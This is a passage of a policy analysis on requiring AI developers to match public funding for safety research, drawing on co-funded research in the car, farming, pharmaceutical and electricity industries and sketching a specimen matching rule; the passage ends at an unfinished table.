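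Companies in these programmes chose to apply for the money, so, as Lach points out, the effect on them may differ from the effect on a company picked at random. A law requiring every developer to match public grants would include companies that would never have applied, and the studies provide little evidence of how those companies would respond. They might increase their spending more than the applicants did, because they had planned to spend so little, or they might put more effort into finding existing work to count towards the match.

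The same methods would not work for AI developers even with better data, because there are too few of them. Lach could not get a precise answer from 11 newly subsidised firms, and most countries have fewer leading AI developers than that. Hardly any companies would fall just above or below a cut-off, where they could be compared.

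## Co-funded research in other industries

Whole industries have shared the cost of research with governments for decades. Their histories can show what made companies pay, even in industries with too few companies for a statistical comparison. Car makers and the US government jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Australian farmers pay research levies that their government matches. European drug companies lend staff and laboratories to projects in which the EU pays the universities. American electricity utilities founded their own research institute in 1972, while the Senate was considering a tax to pay for a public one.

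### Car makers and the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute is a non-profit corporation that funds research on the health effects of vehicle emissions and other pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry chartered it in 1980, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The institute says the head of EPA and the car industry's chief executives had concluded in 1978–79 that there must be a better way to produce science they could trust.

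No law requires the car makers to contribute. But in 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to bar emission controls that themselves create an unreasonable risk to health, so a manufacturer with a new exhaust filter needed evidence that the filter was safe. It could have paid for its own study, but the EPA might not have believed the results.

The EPA provides half of the institute's core funds, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, and the vehicle industry supplies most or all of the rest. The EPA's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, or about $5 million a year, so the institute had about $10 million a year if the industry matched it. That is a small sum for car makers, who split only half of it among themselves.

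The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the institute in the mid-1980s. Its report *Air Quality Standards* listed 24 car and engine makers among the sponsors and 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million. It also reported that the EPA obtained $2 of research for each federal dollar. One of those two dollars was the EPA's own, so the leverage ratio was one, as it must be when costs are split equally.

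EPA and industry officials told the auditors that the institute's work was credible and objective. The credibility probably mattered more to them than the extra money, because a study both sides accept can settle a dispute that rival studies would prolong.

The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the institute's board, but the board appoints the committees below it without needing their approval. A research committee selects projects by competition, and a separate review committee examines every finished study, so the people who judge a study have no funding decision of their own to defend. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, with the review committee's commentary, so a sponsor can't suppress a finding it dislikes.

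Sponsors can still influence the choice of subjects. The institute writes a strategic plan every five years, and it consulted the EPA, industry sponsors and scientists on the plan for 2020 to 2025, according to the Health Effects Institute's *New Report on Air Quality Trends*. A car maker can suggest a research question this way, but it can't choose the researchers.

The hardest test of the Health Effects Institute's independence came in the late 1990s. Researchers at Harvard had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities, and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other risks. The EPA relied on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised to keep its subjects' records confidential,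 so it gave the institute access instead. The institute chose an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to check the work. In 2000 the team put the difference at 28 per cent and found that the link between pollution and death remained when it analysed the data in many other ways.

Car makers provided half of the institute's core funding and would have gained if the study had not held up, so the outcome is good evidence that the institute was independent of them. It is weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, because the result supported the agency's new limits. The car makers also had less to lose than the owners of coal-fired power stations, which produce fine particles too. The car makers have continued to fund the institute.

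### Australia's farm levies

Australia's Rural Research and Development Corporations fund research on particular farming, fishing and forestry industries. Most of them receive a levy that producers must pay by law. The government matches the levy money spent on research dollar for dollar, up to 0.5 per cent of the industry's gross value of production.

The levies are compulsory, but the government normally introduces one only when an industry's own organisations ask for it and show that producers support it. They ask because, without a levy, a farmer who paid for a study of a soil disease would share the benefit with neighbours who paid nothing.

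Australia's rural research and development corporations spent nearly A$490 million in 2008–09, including just under A$220 million from the government, according to the Productivity Commission's *Rural Research and Development Corporations inquiry report* (2011). The Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, saw real strengths in the arrangement, because producers who have paid for research tend to use the results and are reluctant to support projects of no practical value.

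However, the Productivity Commission concluded that public support for industry-focused research was too high, because producers had sound financial reasons to pay for much of it themselves. In its summary of the draft report, the consultancy Frontier Economics said that a significant share of the public money had supported research that industry would have financed anyway, at the expense of research with wider public benefits.

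The Productivity Commission argued in its *Submission to the Rural Research and Development Council* (2011) that public money leaves the country worse off if it merely replaces private money, because collecting taxes has its own costs.

The commission also objected to the cap because an industry that had reached it got no public money for raising its levy further. It proposed to halve the cap over ten years and to pay 20 cents for each dollar of levy above the new cap. The table applies both rules to an industry that produces A$1 billion a year, for which the old cap is A$5 million and the new one A$2.5 million.

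| Producers' levy | Public money under the old cap | Public money under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A$2.5 million | A$2.5 million | A$2.5 million |
| A$5 million | A$5 million | A$3 million |
| A$6 million | A$5 million | A$3.2 million |
| A$15 million | A$5 million | A$5 million |

An industry that raised its levy from A$5 million to A$6 million would get another A$200,000 from the government under the proposal, compared with nothing extra under the old cap. But an industry that left its levy at A$5 million would lose A$2 million of public money. To keep total research at A$10 million, its producers would have to pay about A$6.7 million, a third more than before. The commission expected private contributions to rise by roughly as much as government funding fell, so that total spending might even increase.

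The corporations' council, the CRRDC, disagreed and rejected the lower cap in its reply to the draft report, arguing that it would halve government funding for nearly all the corporations. Halving the A$220 million a year would remove A$110 million. The council also thought it was inconsistent for the commission to call the model sound and then propose cutting its funding. The council's members spend the money, so they would have opposed the cut whether or not the commission was right.

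The economist John Mullen, who had less at stake, put the likely cut at A$75 million a year and called the proposal a "risky experiment based on little evidence", according to Charles Sturt University's *Productivity Commission threatens rural research*. He had a point, because the commission's case relied heavily on producers' incentives. Producers who could afford to replace the public money might still have refused to vote for a higher levy.

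The Australian Government's *Preliminary response to the Productivity Commission report* (2011) rejected the lower cap on the day the government released the commission's report. According to the trade publication Beef Central, the government's final response argued that a cut would reduce total research and could endanger the partnership with industry. The government and the commission made opposite predictions about how producers would respond, but neither prediction was tested because the cap didn't change. Parliament rewrote the levy laws in 2024 but appears to have kept dollar-for-dollar matching and the 0.5 per cent limit.

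A government that introduces a match may therefore find it hard to cut the match later, even after its own adviser has concluded that the money achieves too little. The commission had warned in its submission that any belief that total research spending is too low soon becomes an argument for protecting every existing programme.

### Drug companies' contributions in kind

The EU set up the Innovative Medicines Initiative in December 2007 as a partnership with EFPIA, the federation of European drug companies. A second programme, IMI2, followed in 2014, and the Innovative Health Initiative replaced it in 2021. The EU regulations that created these programmes set the terms of the partnership but don't oblige any company to join.

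The EU's cash goes to universities and other public partners. The large drug companies get none of it and contribute mainly staff time, laboratories and materials, along with some cash. EFPIA's *EU-Industry Contribution to IMI2* gives the original plan, in which the EU would provide €1.638 billion and the drug companies and other partners would together provide the same amount, with €1.425 billion from the companies and €213 million from the other partners.

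Actual spending was slightly lower. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports €1.463 billion from the EU and €1.547 billion from private partners, a leverage ratio of 1.06. The Commission presents this ratio as a strong case for using public money to attract additional research spending. But it also says that the partnership's design determines the ratio, because the rules require equal contributions. The ratio would therefore be near one even if the companies had already planned all of the work.

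The reported ratio also depends on which projects an evaluator counts. According to Research Professional News' *EU medicines initiative assessed* (2016), an evaluation that year of nine completed projects found that industry had added €1.64 for each euro from the EU. For the first programme as a whole, the Commission gives a ratio of only 0.977.

A company may assign scientists who were already looking for early signs of diabetes to a joint project on the same subject and count their salaries, which it would have paid anyway, as its contribution. The public may still gain a lot because the scientists now share data with universities and rival companies, but that gain comes from the sharing, not from extra spending.

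An outside review covered by Science|Business, a research policy news service, found that the initiative had mobilised substantial private investment, though mainly in kind. It also found too little quantitative data to show that the programme would keep the European industry at the forefront. *More private than public* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a "litany of problems" with industry's in-kind funding. It argues that drug companies dominated the research agenda, the annual programmes and the choice of topics, and that the initiative's scientific committee did little to correct the imbalance.

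The Commission's criticisms are milder but partly overlap. Some participants thought certain groups of applicants had better chances than others. Patients' and health professionals' organisations took part in 63 per cent of IMI2 projects, well short of the 80 per cent target.

The Commission is much more positive about the results, which include an approved Ebola vaccine and nearly 10,000 scientific papers. It counts 439 substantial research assets, such as possible drugs and diagnostic tests, against a target of 50. The programme may have done very well, or the target may have been too low. Useful results also don't prove that companies wouldn't have done the work without the programme. IMI2 supported only two of the clinical studies behind a new antibiotic combination that the EU approved in 2024, so at least that success probably owed something to the companies' own plans.

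The Innovative Health Initiative changed how the partnership chooses its research. It admitted trade associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology, so drug companies are no longer the only industry representatives. A larger advisory panel, which includes health professionals and regulators, replaced the scientific committee. Anyone can now propose topics through a website, and the initiative runs more calls with broad themes that give applicants more freedom to define their own projects.

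These reforms address the complaint about who sets the agenda better than the complaint about accounting. Companies still contribute mostly in kind, and the partnership still requires equal shares. The Commission's accounts also include a separate category for in-kind contributions to "additional activities", which companies do outside the jointly funded projects. An outsider would find it even harder to tell this work from ordinary business.

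An agreement to share costs equally does not guarantee that companies will pay. Private members of another EU partnership, which builds supercomputers, promised in-kind contributions of €420 million but delivered only €18.4 million, about 4 per cent, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*. The article describes an annual report by the EU's auditors, who suggested that some targets might have to be lower in future. IMI2's private partners, by contrast, provided €1.547 billion, about 94 per cent of the original plan, probably because the drug companies wanted the work done.

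### The utilities and the threatened tax

A 1965 blackout across the north-eastern United States drew attention to how little electricity utilities spent on research. They had traditionally relied on equipment manufacturers for it. Their joint research programme cost only $7–10 million a year, whereas an industry study called for an average of $1 billion a year over three decades, possibly including government money.

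In the early 1970s Senators Magnuson and Hollings proposed that a federal agency do the research, funded by a tax on each kilowatt-hour of electricity. EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) reports that in March 1972 Shearon Harris, the president of the utilities' trade association, asked the senators for time to set up a research institute. They gave him a year, and he promised to support the tax himself if the industry failed. He then told the utilities' chief executives that they could run the programme themselves only if they organised it within the year.

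The result was the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The journal is EPRI's own magazine and usually portrays its founders favorably, so its open account of the threat is convincing. EPRI (1981) also describes the institute as an alternative to the Senate's proposal.

By 1978 EPRI had an annual budget of about $220 million, at least 22 times what the utilities had spent on their earlier joint programme. Some of this money probably replaced other research. Harris saw a danger that the institute would weaken manufacturers' reasons to invest. Utilities also brought EPRI problems they might otherwise have had to solve themselves, such as the repeated failure of equipment for cleaning power station smoke, on which they had already spent $400 million. But even if half of EPRI's budget had replaced other spending, the remaining $110 million would be at least 11 times the old joint budget.

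The threat worked partly because the utilities could satisfy the senators at little cost to themselves. State regulators set electricity prices and allowed utilities to recover approved research costs from customers. The regulators' national association had backed the plan in 1971, which made it easier for utilities to pass on their contributions. Customers would therefore pay for the research either way, through a federal tax or through their ordinary bills, but the utilities stood to gain control of the programme by acting first.

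The utilities kept that control. In 1981, about 450 industry representatives sat on the committees that reviewed EPRI's projects and priorities. The institute also had a 25-member advisory council, including seven state regulators, to represent the public interest, but it could only comment. Under the utilities' direction, the institute moved from mainly long-term research to more immediate technical problems. The Health Effects Institute's funders have no comparable control over its committees.

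Membership was voluntary, and EPRI's 650 sponsors in 1981 represented about 70 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The owners of the other 30 per cent could benefit from at least some of the results without contributing. This did little harm while each utility had a regional monopoly, because a company that paid did not lose customers to one that didn't.

Then the government began to open the market to competition. From 1994 to 1996, members' inflation-adjusted contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million to $300 million, according to GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998). Of 80 companies the auditors contacted, 12 left the institute and most of the others paid less. Research managers said they now judged projects by whether they would soon help lower prices. Many companies moved money from shared research to projects whose results they could keep to themselves. *Research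 Support for the Power Industry*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that electric and gas companies cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996.

Some utility managers and EPRI officials responded by suggesting a compulsory national charge on all electricity entering the grid, which would have stopped companies from gaining an advantage by not paying. The charge closely resembled the tax that the industry had created EPRI to avoid, except that EPRI could have received the money. Even a compulsory charge may not be paid in full. The gas industry's research institute depended on a similar charge on pipelines, but pipeline companies could reduce their payments when competition forced them to discount their prices.

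EPRI survived without the charge. EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*, an undated trade directory entry, puts EPRI members' share of US utility revenue at about 90 per cent. That figure measures membership and doesn't show how much each utility contributes.

### Compulsion, threat or self-interest

The law did not make companies match public money in any of the four programmes. The closest case is Australia, where the law makes producers pay first and the government then adds its share.

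| Programme | Private contribution | Form | Main reason for paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | About $5 million a year in 2015–2020, if industry matched the EPA | Cash | Evidence that regulators would accept |
| Australian rural corporations | About A$270 million in 2008–09 | Mostly levies | A legal duty that the industries had requested |
| IMI2 | €1.547 billion over the whole programme | Mostly in kind | Shared research of commercial value |
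| Electric Power Research Institute | About $220 million in 1978 | Cash | The threat of a federal tax |

The evidence that co-funding brought in new money is strongest for the threat of a tax. The utilities had spent very little on joint research for years, then increased their spending enormously once the Senate gave them a deadline. The threat was also more credible than a threat to withhold a grant, because carrying it out would not have harmed the research. If the utilities had still refused to fund the research, Congress could have passed the tax and used the proceeds to pay for it.

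The utilities' contributions held up for two decades while regulators let them pass the cost on to customers, but fell by nearly 30 per cent in two years once the utilities expected to compete. By then the bill had long ceased to be a threat, and nothing required a company to stay.

Australia's compulsory levies have been more durable, since producers can't drop out after a bad year or when a new competitor appears. The Productivity Commission criticized the government's match, not the levies. The levies very likely increased research, because thousands of farmers would have struggled to fund it voluntarily. The match may have added much less, since an industry with a working levy already has a way to pay for the research it wants.

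Self-interest led drug companies to contribute large sums, but it also makes their contributions the hardest to call additional, because a company that wants the research might have done it anyway. The Health Effects Institute is a partial exception. Car makers could pay for studies of exhaust fumes without the EPA, but they needed joint funding to get results that the EPA would trust, so some of their contributions may well be additional. This depended on a regulator that based its decisions on the evidence and on sponsors that were willing to give up control of the research.

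The utilities' history gives a government the least reason to hope that AI developers will keep paying voluntarily. Developers already compete with one another, as the utilities were only starting to do in the 1990s, and no regulator guarantees that developers can recover the cost of shared research from their customers.

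## How to write a matching requirement

Developers may not keep paying for shared safety research voluntarily, so a government that depends on their money needs a law. Its drafters have to decide who pays and when, how much each company owes, which spending counts and what happens to a company that refuses. Most of these decisions stop companies from avoiding payment in one way but make it easier in another.

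### Who pays

A duty on every AI developer would fall mainly on firms too small to fund research, so drafters set thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill on AI safety, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sorts the bigger ones into two tiers. A "large frontier developer" had revenue above $50 million over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research spending keeps the focus on a handful of companies and off start-ups.

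To be covered, a company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, while Anthropic's framework requires only one. According to Baker Botts, that framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The table applies both sets of thresholds to three invented companies, assuming that each company's figures stayed the same for three years and that "research" and "development" mean the same thing.

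| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | FRONTIER Act tier | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing start-up | $100 million | $500 million | Large | Not covered |
| Laboratory with nothing on sale | $0 | $4 billion | None | Covered |
| Established developer | $20 billion | $10 billion | Very large | Covered |

The problem is the laboratory in the middle row, which could train a very capable model for its own use and owe nothing under the bill's two tiers because it has no revenue. For a matching requirement, the spending test alone would be enough, since a company that can spend $4 billion on AI can afford a few million for safety research.

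The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' figures together, so a developer can't avoid the thresholds by splitting itself into smaller companies. It also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training gets much cheaper, a company below the thresholds might build a dangerous model, and only Congress could bring that company under the law. Developers and their allies usually press for higher thresholds. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, records that the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold to address opposition.

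### When the duty begins

The simplest rule requires developers to pay when the government does. If the legislature puts $100 million into a research fund, developers owe their share within, say, 90 days. But each public dollar costs developers another dollar, so they have a reason to lobby against public funding. They also owe nothing in a year when the legislature doesn't provide any money.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, so that they pay when they create the risk. A flat fee would encourage fewer, larger runs, so the proposed fee depends on the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

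A third possibility is to delay the requirement until models reach a certain level of capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers devote a quarter of their computing to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the 25 per cent figure on nuclear power stations, which often spend 20 to 30 per cent of their capital costs on safety. The comparison is loose because that spending covers things like containment buildings, which are not research. ptd concedes that the assumed link between the score and the danger is heavily simplified.

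A capability trigger spares developers the cost while their models are still fairly harmless. But developers know their own models best, and a developer whose model was close to the threshold could delay the tests that would show the model had crossed it. The money would also arrive late, because it takes years to train researchers.

### The ratio and each developer's share

If developers can count existing work toward the match, only a higher ratio can get new money from them. If they can't, the ratio mostly determines how taxpayers and developers share the cost, and one to one is easy to defend. A much higher ratio could raise more money than the available researchers can use well.

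The law also has to divide the total among developers, or each will wait for the others to pay. The table compares three ways to divide $100 million among three developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development spending | $20 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Revenue | $30 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
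| Shares by revenue | $75 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Shares by spending | $50 million | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |

Splitting the match equally would cost C 0.67 per cent of its AI spending and A only 0.17 per cent. Splitting it by revenue would favour B, which spends three times as much as C on building models but doesn't yet have as many customers for them. Spending on AI development probably tracks the risk better than revenue does.

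The FRONTIER Act's definition of that spending would need to change, because it includes security and evaluation. If A spent another $1 billion on those, its share would rise by about $1.2 million. The increase is trivial, but a law meant to increase safety work shouldn't charge developers for doing it. Drafters could deduct safety spending before calculating the shares.

Each developer should owe only its own share. If the others had to pay the share of a company that refused, they would have an excuse to refuse too.

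### What counts

US federal agencies already have rules for what a grant recipient may count as its contribution. Under 2 CFR 200.306, the main regulation on cost sharing, a contribution must be verifiable from the recipient's records, necessary for the project, and not counted towards another federal grant. Donated goods count at no more than their fair market value. For the computing credits in the earlier example, that would probably be the $70 million that large customers pay, rather than the $100 million list price or the $30 million it costs to supply them.

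These conditions would stop a developer from counting one gift towards two American grants, but the developer could still report the same gift to the British government. They also leave out the most important test, which is whether the developer would have spent the money anyway.

Accepting only cash would remove the valuation problem and prevent the developer from passing off its engineers' salaries as a contribution. But it would also deprive researchers of what they most lack, access to the companies' best models. A law could avoid this by requiring access separately, without reducing the cash owed.

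Drafters who let developers count their own work as a match need to define safety research. They can list the permitted subjects in the law, but the list will soon be out of date, and developers will word their project descriptions to fit it. Or they can let a panel of scientists judge each project, which is slower and makes the result harder to predict. Either way, the law should exclude work that another law already requires. Otherwise, if the FRONTIER Act passed, a developer might count the audits required by that act as its match.

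### The baseline

Last year's spending is a poor baseline, though an obvious one, because the developers that spent the least would have the lowest requirement. Suppose one developer spent $200 million on safety research last year and another spent $20 million, and each has to add $30 million. The first must now spend $230 million and the second only $50 million.

A baseline of this kind can reduce safety research before the law takes effect. If the first developer starts a $30 million project now, its baseline rises to $230 million and it will have to spend $260 million to comply. If it waits until the law begins, the same project satisfies the requirement. A legislature might debate the bill for two years, and the developer would have a reason to delay the project that whole time.

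Setting the baseline at average spending in the years before anyone proposed the law would remove the incentive to wait. But that baseline would soon be too low for companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, so its 2023 safety spending would be an easy target today. A baseline set as a share of each company's AI spending would rise with that spending, though it would still be lower for a company that had always neglected safety.

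American education law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because school districts that receive federal grants are tempted to cut their own spending. Two kinds of clause are meant to prevent this. The first, a maintenance-of-effort clause, sets a minimum for the district's own spending. Under the main federal schools law, the minimum is generally 90 per cent of the previous year's level, in total or per pupil. The rule for special education is stricter. A district normally can't spend less than it did the year before, and if it does, the required level stays where it was before the cut. Exceptions include cuts made because the district has finished paying for an expensive building.

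The other clause requires districts to use federal money to "supplement, not supplant" their own. For years, auditors presumed that a district had broken this rule if it spent the grant on something that another law required, or that it had funded with its own money the year before. The district could rebut this with evidence. Congress changed the test for the largest programme in 2015, partly because districts were choosing separate projects just to satisfy auditors. A district now has to show that it distributes its own money among schools regardless of which ones get federal money.

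The old presumptions would work better than the new test for AI developers, since a company has no public formula for distributing its research budget. An auditor could presume that any project on last year's list was not new. A developer might then close a project and reopen it under another name, but payroll records would show the same staff working on it.

A funder can also ask applicants whether they would do the project without the grant, as the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund does, but their answers are hard to check. A developer could make its answer more convincing by sharing an internal budget from before the grant was announced, in which managers had turned the project down.

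### Who receives the money

If a government let researchers find their own corporate partners, the match would favour laboratories with connections at AI companies, and those are probably not the laboratories most likely to publish findings that embarrass the companies. The National Science Board, which sets policy for the NSF, had a similar concern about ordinary grants, where it thought cost sharing favoured wealthy universities. It was also concerned that applicants felt they had to offer money to have a chance of winning. In 2004 it ended most of the agency's cost-sharing requirements. In 2009 it recommended bringing them back only for a few programmes that depended on partnerships with industry or the states, and banning applicants from volunteering contributions.

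If an independent fund collects the developers' money and chooses the projects itself, researchers don't have to please a sponsor. However, the fund's managers may come to depend on a few companies' goodwill, especially for access to models, and they may be worse than a developer's own staff at judging which problems are urgent. The fund could reasonably copy the Health Effects Institute, whose sponsors agree on the board but have no say over the committees below it.

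### Audits and penalties

The FRONTIER Act's rules on auditors could apply to a matching requirement with few changes. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor, who presumably wants to be hired again next year. For the largest developers, the bill adds a second reviewer with a government licence, who must report to the developer and the government at the same time. Having the government assign the auditor and bill the developer would be safer still.

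An auditor could confirm a cash payment in an afternoon, but checking that a developer had not cut its other safety work would require its payroll, its computing records and some idea of what its staff actually did. Companies will resist the more detailed audit. The concessions that raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 also removed its requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

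The penalty for refusing to match has to be larger than the match itself. The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a large developer that fails to register or pay its registration fee. If that were the penalty for refusing to match, developer B, which owes $37.5 million, would save almost $34 million by breaking the law. For breaches of its transparency rules, the bill allows up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which would be more than enough if courts imposed anything close to the maximum.

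Heavy penalties work best when the duty is clear, such as paying $37.5 million into a fund. A company facing a large fine for misjudging whether a project was safety research would have good grounds to challenge the law as too vague.

### California's proposed spending floor

State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would instead require major AI developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW. Becker, who calls AI an "existential risk", announced the bill in October 2026.

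The proposal would set a minimum for developers' spending on safety research, without requiring public funding first. KALW doesn't give a percentage or specify whether it would apply to money, staff or computing. No bill text appears to be public. KALW reports in its headline that Becker plans to introduce the bill, but in the article that he is introducing it. The headline is probably right, because California's lawmakers were between sessions. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that in late October they were still promising a "comprehensive" package for when they returned.

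A floor needs no baseline, and it puts the burden on companies that have done least. If a developer spends R on research and S on safety research, and the floor is a share p, it has to add

pR − S

or nothing, if S is already large enough. Suppose R is $10 billion, S is $300 million and p is 5 per cent. The developer owes $500 million of safety research and has to add $200 million.

The developer can avoid this by relabelling product work as safety research, which raises S, or by shrinking R. If it reclassified $4 billion of its research as product engineering, the floor would drop to 5 per cent of $6 billion, or $300 million, and it would already comply. Becker's independent verification would therefore have to cover the whole research budget. A company that spends more than the floor could also treat it as a target and cut back to it without penalty.

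The public reports might be the most useful part of the bill, because nobody can set a sensible baseline for a match without knowing how much developers budget for safety. Even a floor too low to change any developer's spending would provide those figures, if verification were strict.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Governor Newsom published his own recommendations on 18 November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists independent testing, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its successors, but no minimum for research. Newsom wants the legislature to pass his proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Congress could also be an obstacle. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft package that would override, for three years, state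 laws on how companies build AI models, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Those laws might well include a research minimum. In September the FRONTIER Act itself was still waiting for a committee hearing.

### Quadratic funding

Trout's proposal lets developers decide which research gets public money, by backing it with some of their own. Developers and research institutions propose projects, developers contribute to whichever they like, and the government adds to each project according to a formula that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. If n developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

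F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The government pays the difference between F and what the developers gave. If one developer gives $4 million, F is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, F is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, and the government adds $12 million. Developers give $4 million in both cases, but support from four companies is evidence that the research benefits more than one of them.

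In the earlier example, a $50 million method for detecting dangerous behaviour was worth $20 million to each of five developers, so none would pay for it alone. Under quadratic funding, each needs to give only $2 million, because (5 × √2)² = 50, and the government adds the other $40 million. If one developer dropped out, total funding would fall to $32 million and the project would fail, so each has a strong reason to pay $2 million for something worth $20 million.

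The square roots make each developer act as though it took the others' benefits into account. When all five give the same amount, an extra dollar from one of them raises F by about $5, so each developer will keep contributing as long as another dollar of research is worth at least 20 cents to it. They stop at the efficient amount, where another dollar of research is worth 20 cents to each developer and a dollar to all five together, which equals its cost.

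The calculation leaves out everyone who isn't contributing, including the public. Trout deals with this through the fee on training runs, which would depend on experts' estimates of the risk of a disaster. Research that lowers the risk would then lower the fee, giving developers a financial reason to support research that protects outsiders. This works only if the estimates are accurate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and try to encourage honesty by rewarding answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

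The government may also run out of money. If the five developers each gave $10 million to a larger project, F would be $250 million and the government would owe $200 million. If the government had only $100 million, it could pay half of every top-up. But an extra dollar from one developer would then raise the project's funding by $3 instead of $5, so developers would have less reason to give more.

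The most serious weakness is collusion. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $2 million on a project of their own. Neither project gets a top-up, because each has a single backer. If both developers instead split their money evenly between the two projects, each project receives (1 + 1)², or $4 million. The developers have spent no more than they planned, and the government has paid $4 million for two projects that would have gone ahead anyway. A single company can gain even more by posing as several backers. If it and three of its shell companies each give $1 million to the same project, the project receives $16 million.

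Trout recognises both problems and calls for basic defences against them. Shell companies should be easier to detect. The FRONTIER Act would make private developers disclose anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of them, and a fund could treat companies under common control as one contributor. Collusion is harder to prove, because two developers who liked each other's projects would make the same payments as two who had struck a deal. With so few companies, a deal would also be easy to arrange. Trout would fine developers for colluding in the expert survey and reward those who reported it, and a matching requirement could do the same.

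Quadratic funding also reverses the usual match. In the $50 million example, developers supply 25 cents for each public dollar. But they also pay the fees that fund the top-ups, so taxpayers might contribute little. Trout says the method needs more testing and the programme should have an expiry date.

### Match, floor or levy

The simplest alternative is a levy that pays an independent fund, which is very close to a compulsory match. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C spent a combined $40 billion on AI and owed $100 million. A levy of 0.25 per cent on that spending would charge them the same amounts. In later years, the levy would grow with the companies' AI spending, while the match would grow with the public money.

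Suppose the three developers now spend $400 million (2 per cent of their other AI spending), $150 million (1 per cent) and $200 million (4 per cent) on their own safety research. The table shows the effect of adding a 2 per cent floor if nobody relabels or cuts any spending.

| | One-to-one match for $100 million | Floor of 2 per cent | Levy of 0.25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
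| B adds | $37.5 million | $150 million | $37.5 million |
| C adds | $12.5 million | $0 | $12.5 million |
| All three add | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| All three add if their budgets double | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| Who chooses the research | The fund | Each developer | The fund |

Becker's approach looks strongest on the amounts. Because it sets a minimum for the total, it also limits how far a company can offset new safety work by cutting old work, although C could still halve its safety budget and comply. But the money stays inside the companies, which can spend it on questions that suit them, and the approach depends on how safety research is defined. A levy or a cash match pays for research that developers don't control, and nobody has to classify the payment, but developers can get the money back by cutting their own safety budgets.

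Trout's scheme is a levy that distributes its proceeds through quadratic funding. It relies on the companies to choose projects, where an ordinary fund would rely on scientific reviewers. The companies may know more than reviewers about which research would reduce risk, but they have no reason to support a study that would merely embarrass them all.

In California, the choice may depend on votes in the legislature. The state's constitution requires two thirds of each house to approve a tax, and it treats most compulsory charges as taxes. A levy would probably need that majority, and a match paid into a state fund might too. A floor probably wouldn't, because companies wouldn't be paying the state.

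### A specimen rule

The rule below combines a cash match with a maintenance-of-effort clause, so that developers can't pay for the match by cutting their own safety work.

1. The rule applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
2. When the legislature puts money into the safety research fund, these developers together owe the fund the same amount in cash within 90 days. The fund may spend the public money without waiting for theirs.
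3. Developers divide the amount in proportion to their AI development spending, not counting safety research. Each owes only its own share.
4. Each developer must keep its own safety research at the share of its other AI spending that it averaged in the three years before the bill's publication. It may leave out one-off purchases and work that other laws require. It pays any shortfall to the fund.
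5. No developer may choose the fund's projects or delay publication of their results. Developers must give the fund's researchers reasonable access to their models, which does not reduce what they owe.
6. The government assigns an auditor to each developer and charges the developer for the work. The fund publishes each developer's total safety spending.
7. A developer that has not paid by the deadline owes twice the amount, and the extra money also goes to the fund.
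8. The rule expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The second clause removes the commitment problem, because the government no longer has to threaten to withhold research money it would rather spend. The last clause is there because the Australian government found its match so hard to cut.

Suppose the legislature provides $100 million. A pays $50 million, B pays $37.5 million and C pays $12.5 million, so the fund has $200 million. The effect on total research depends on what the three do with their own safety budgets, which total $750 million.

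| Situation | Public money | Developers' match | Developers' own safety research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
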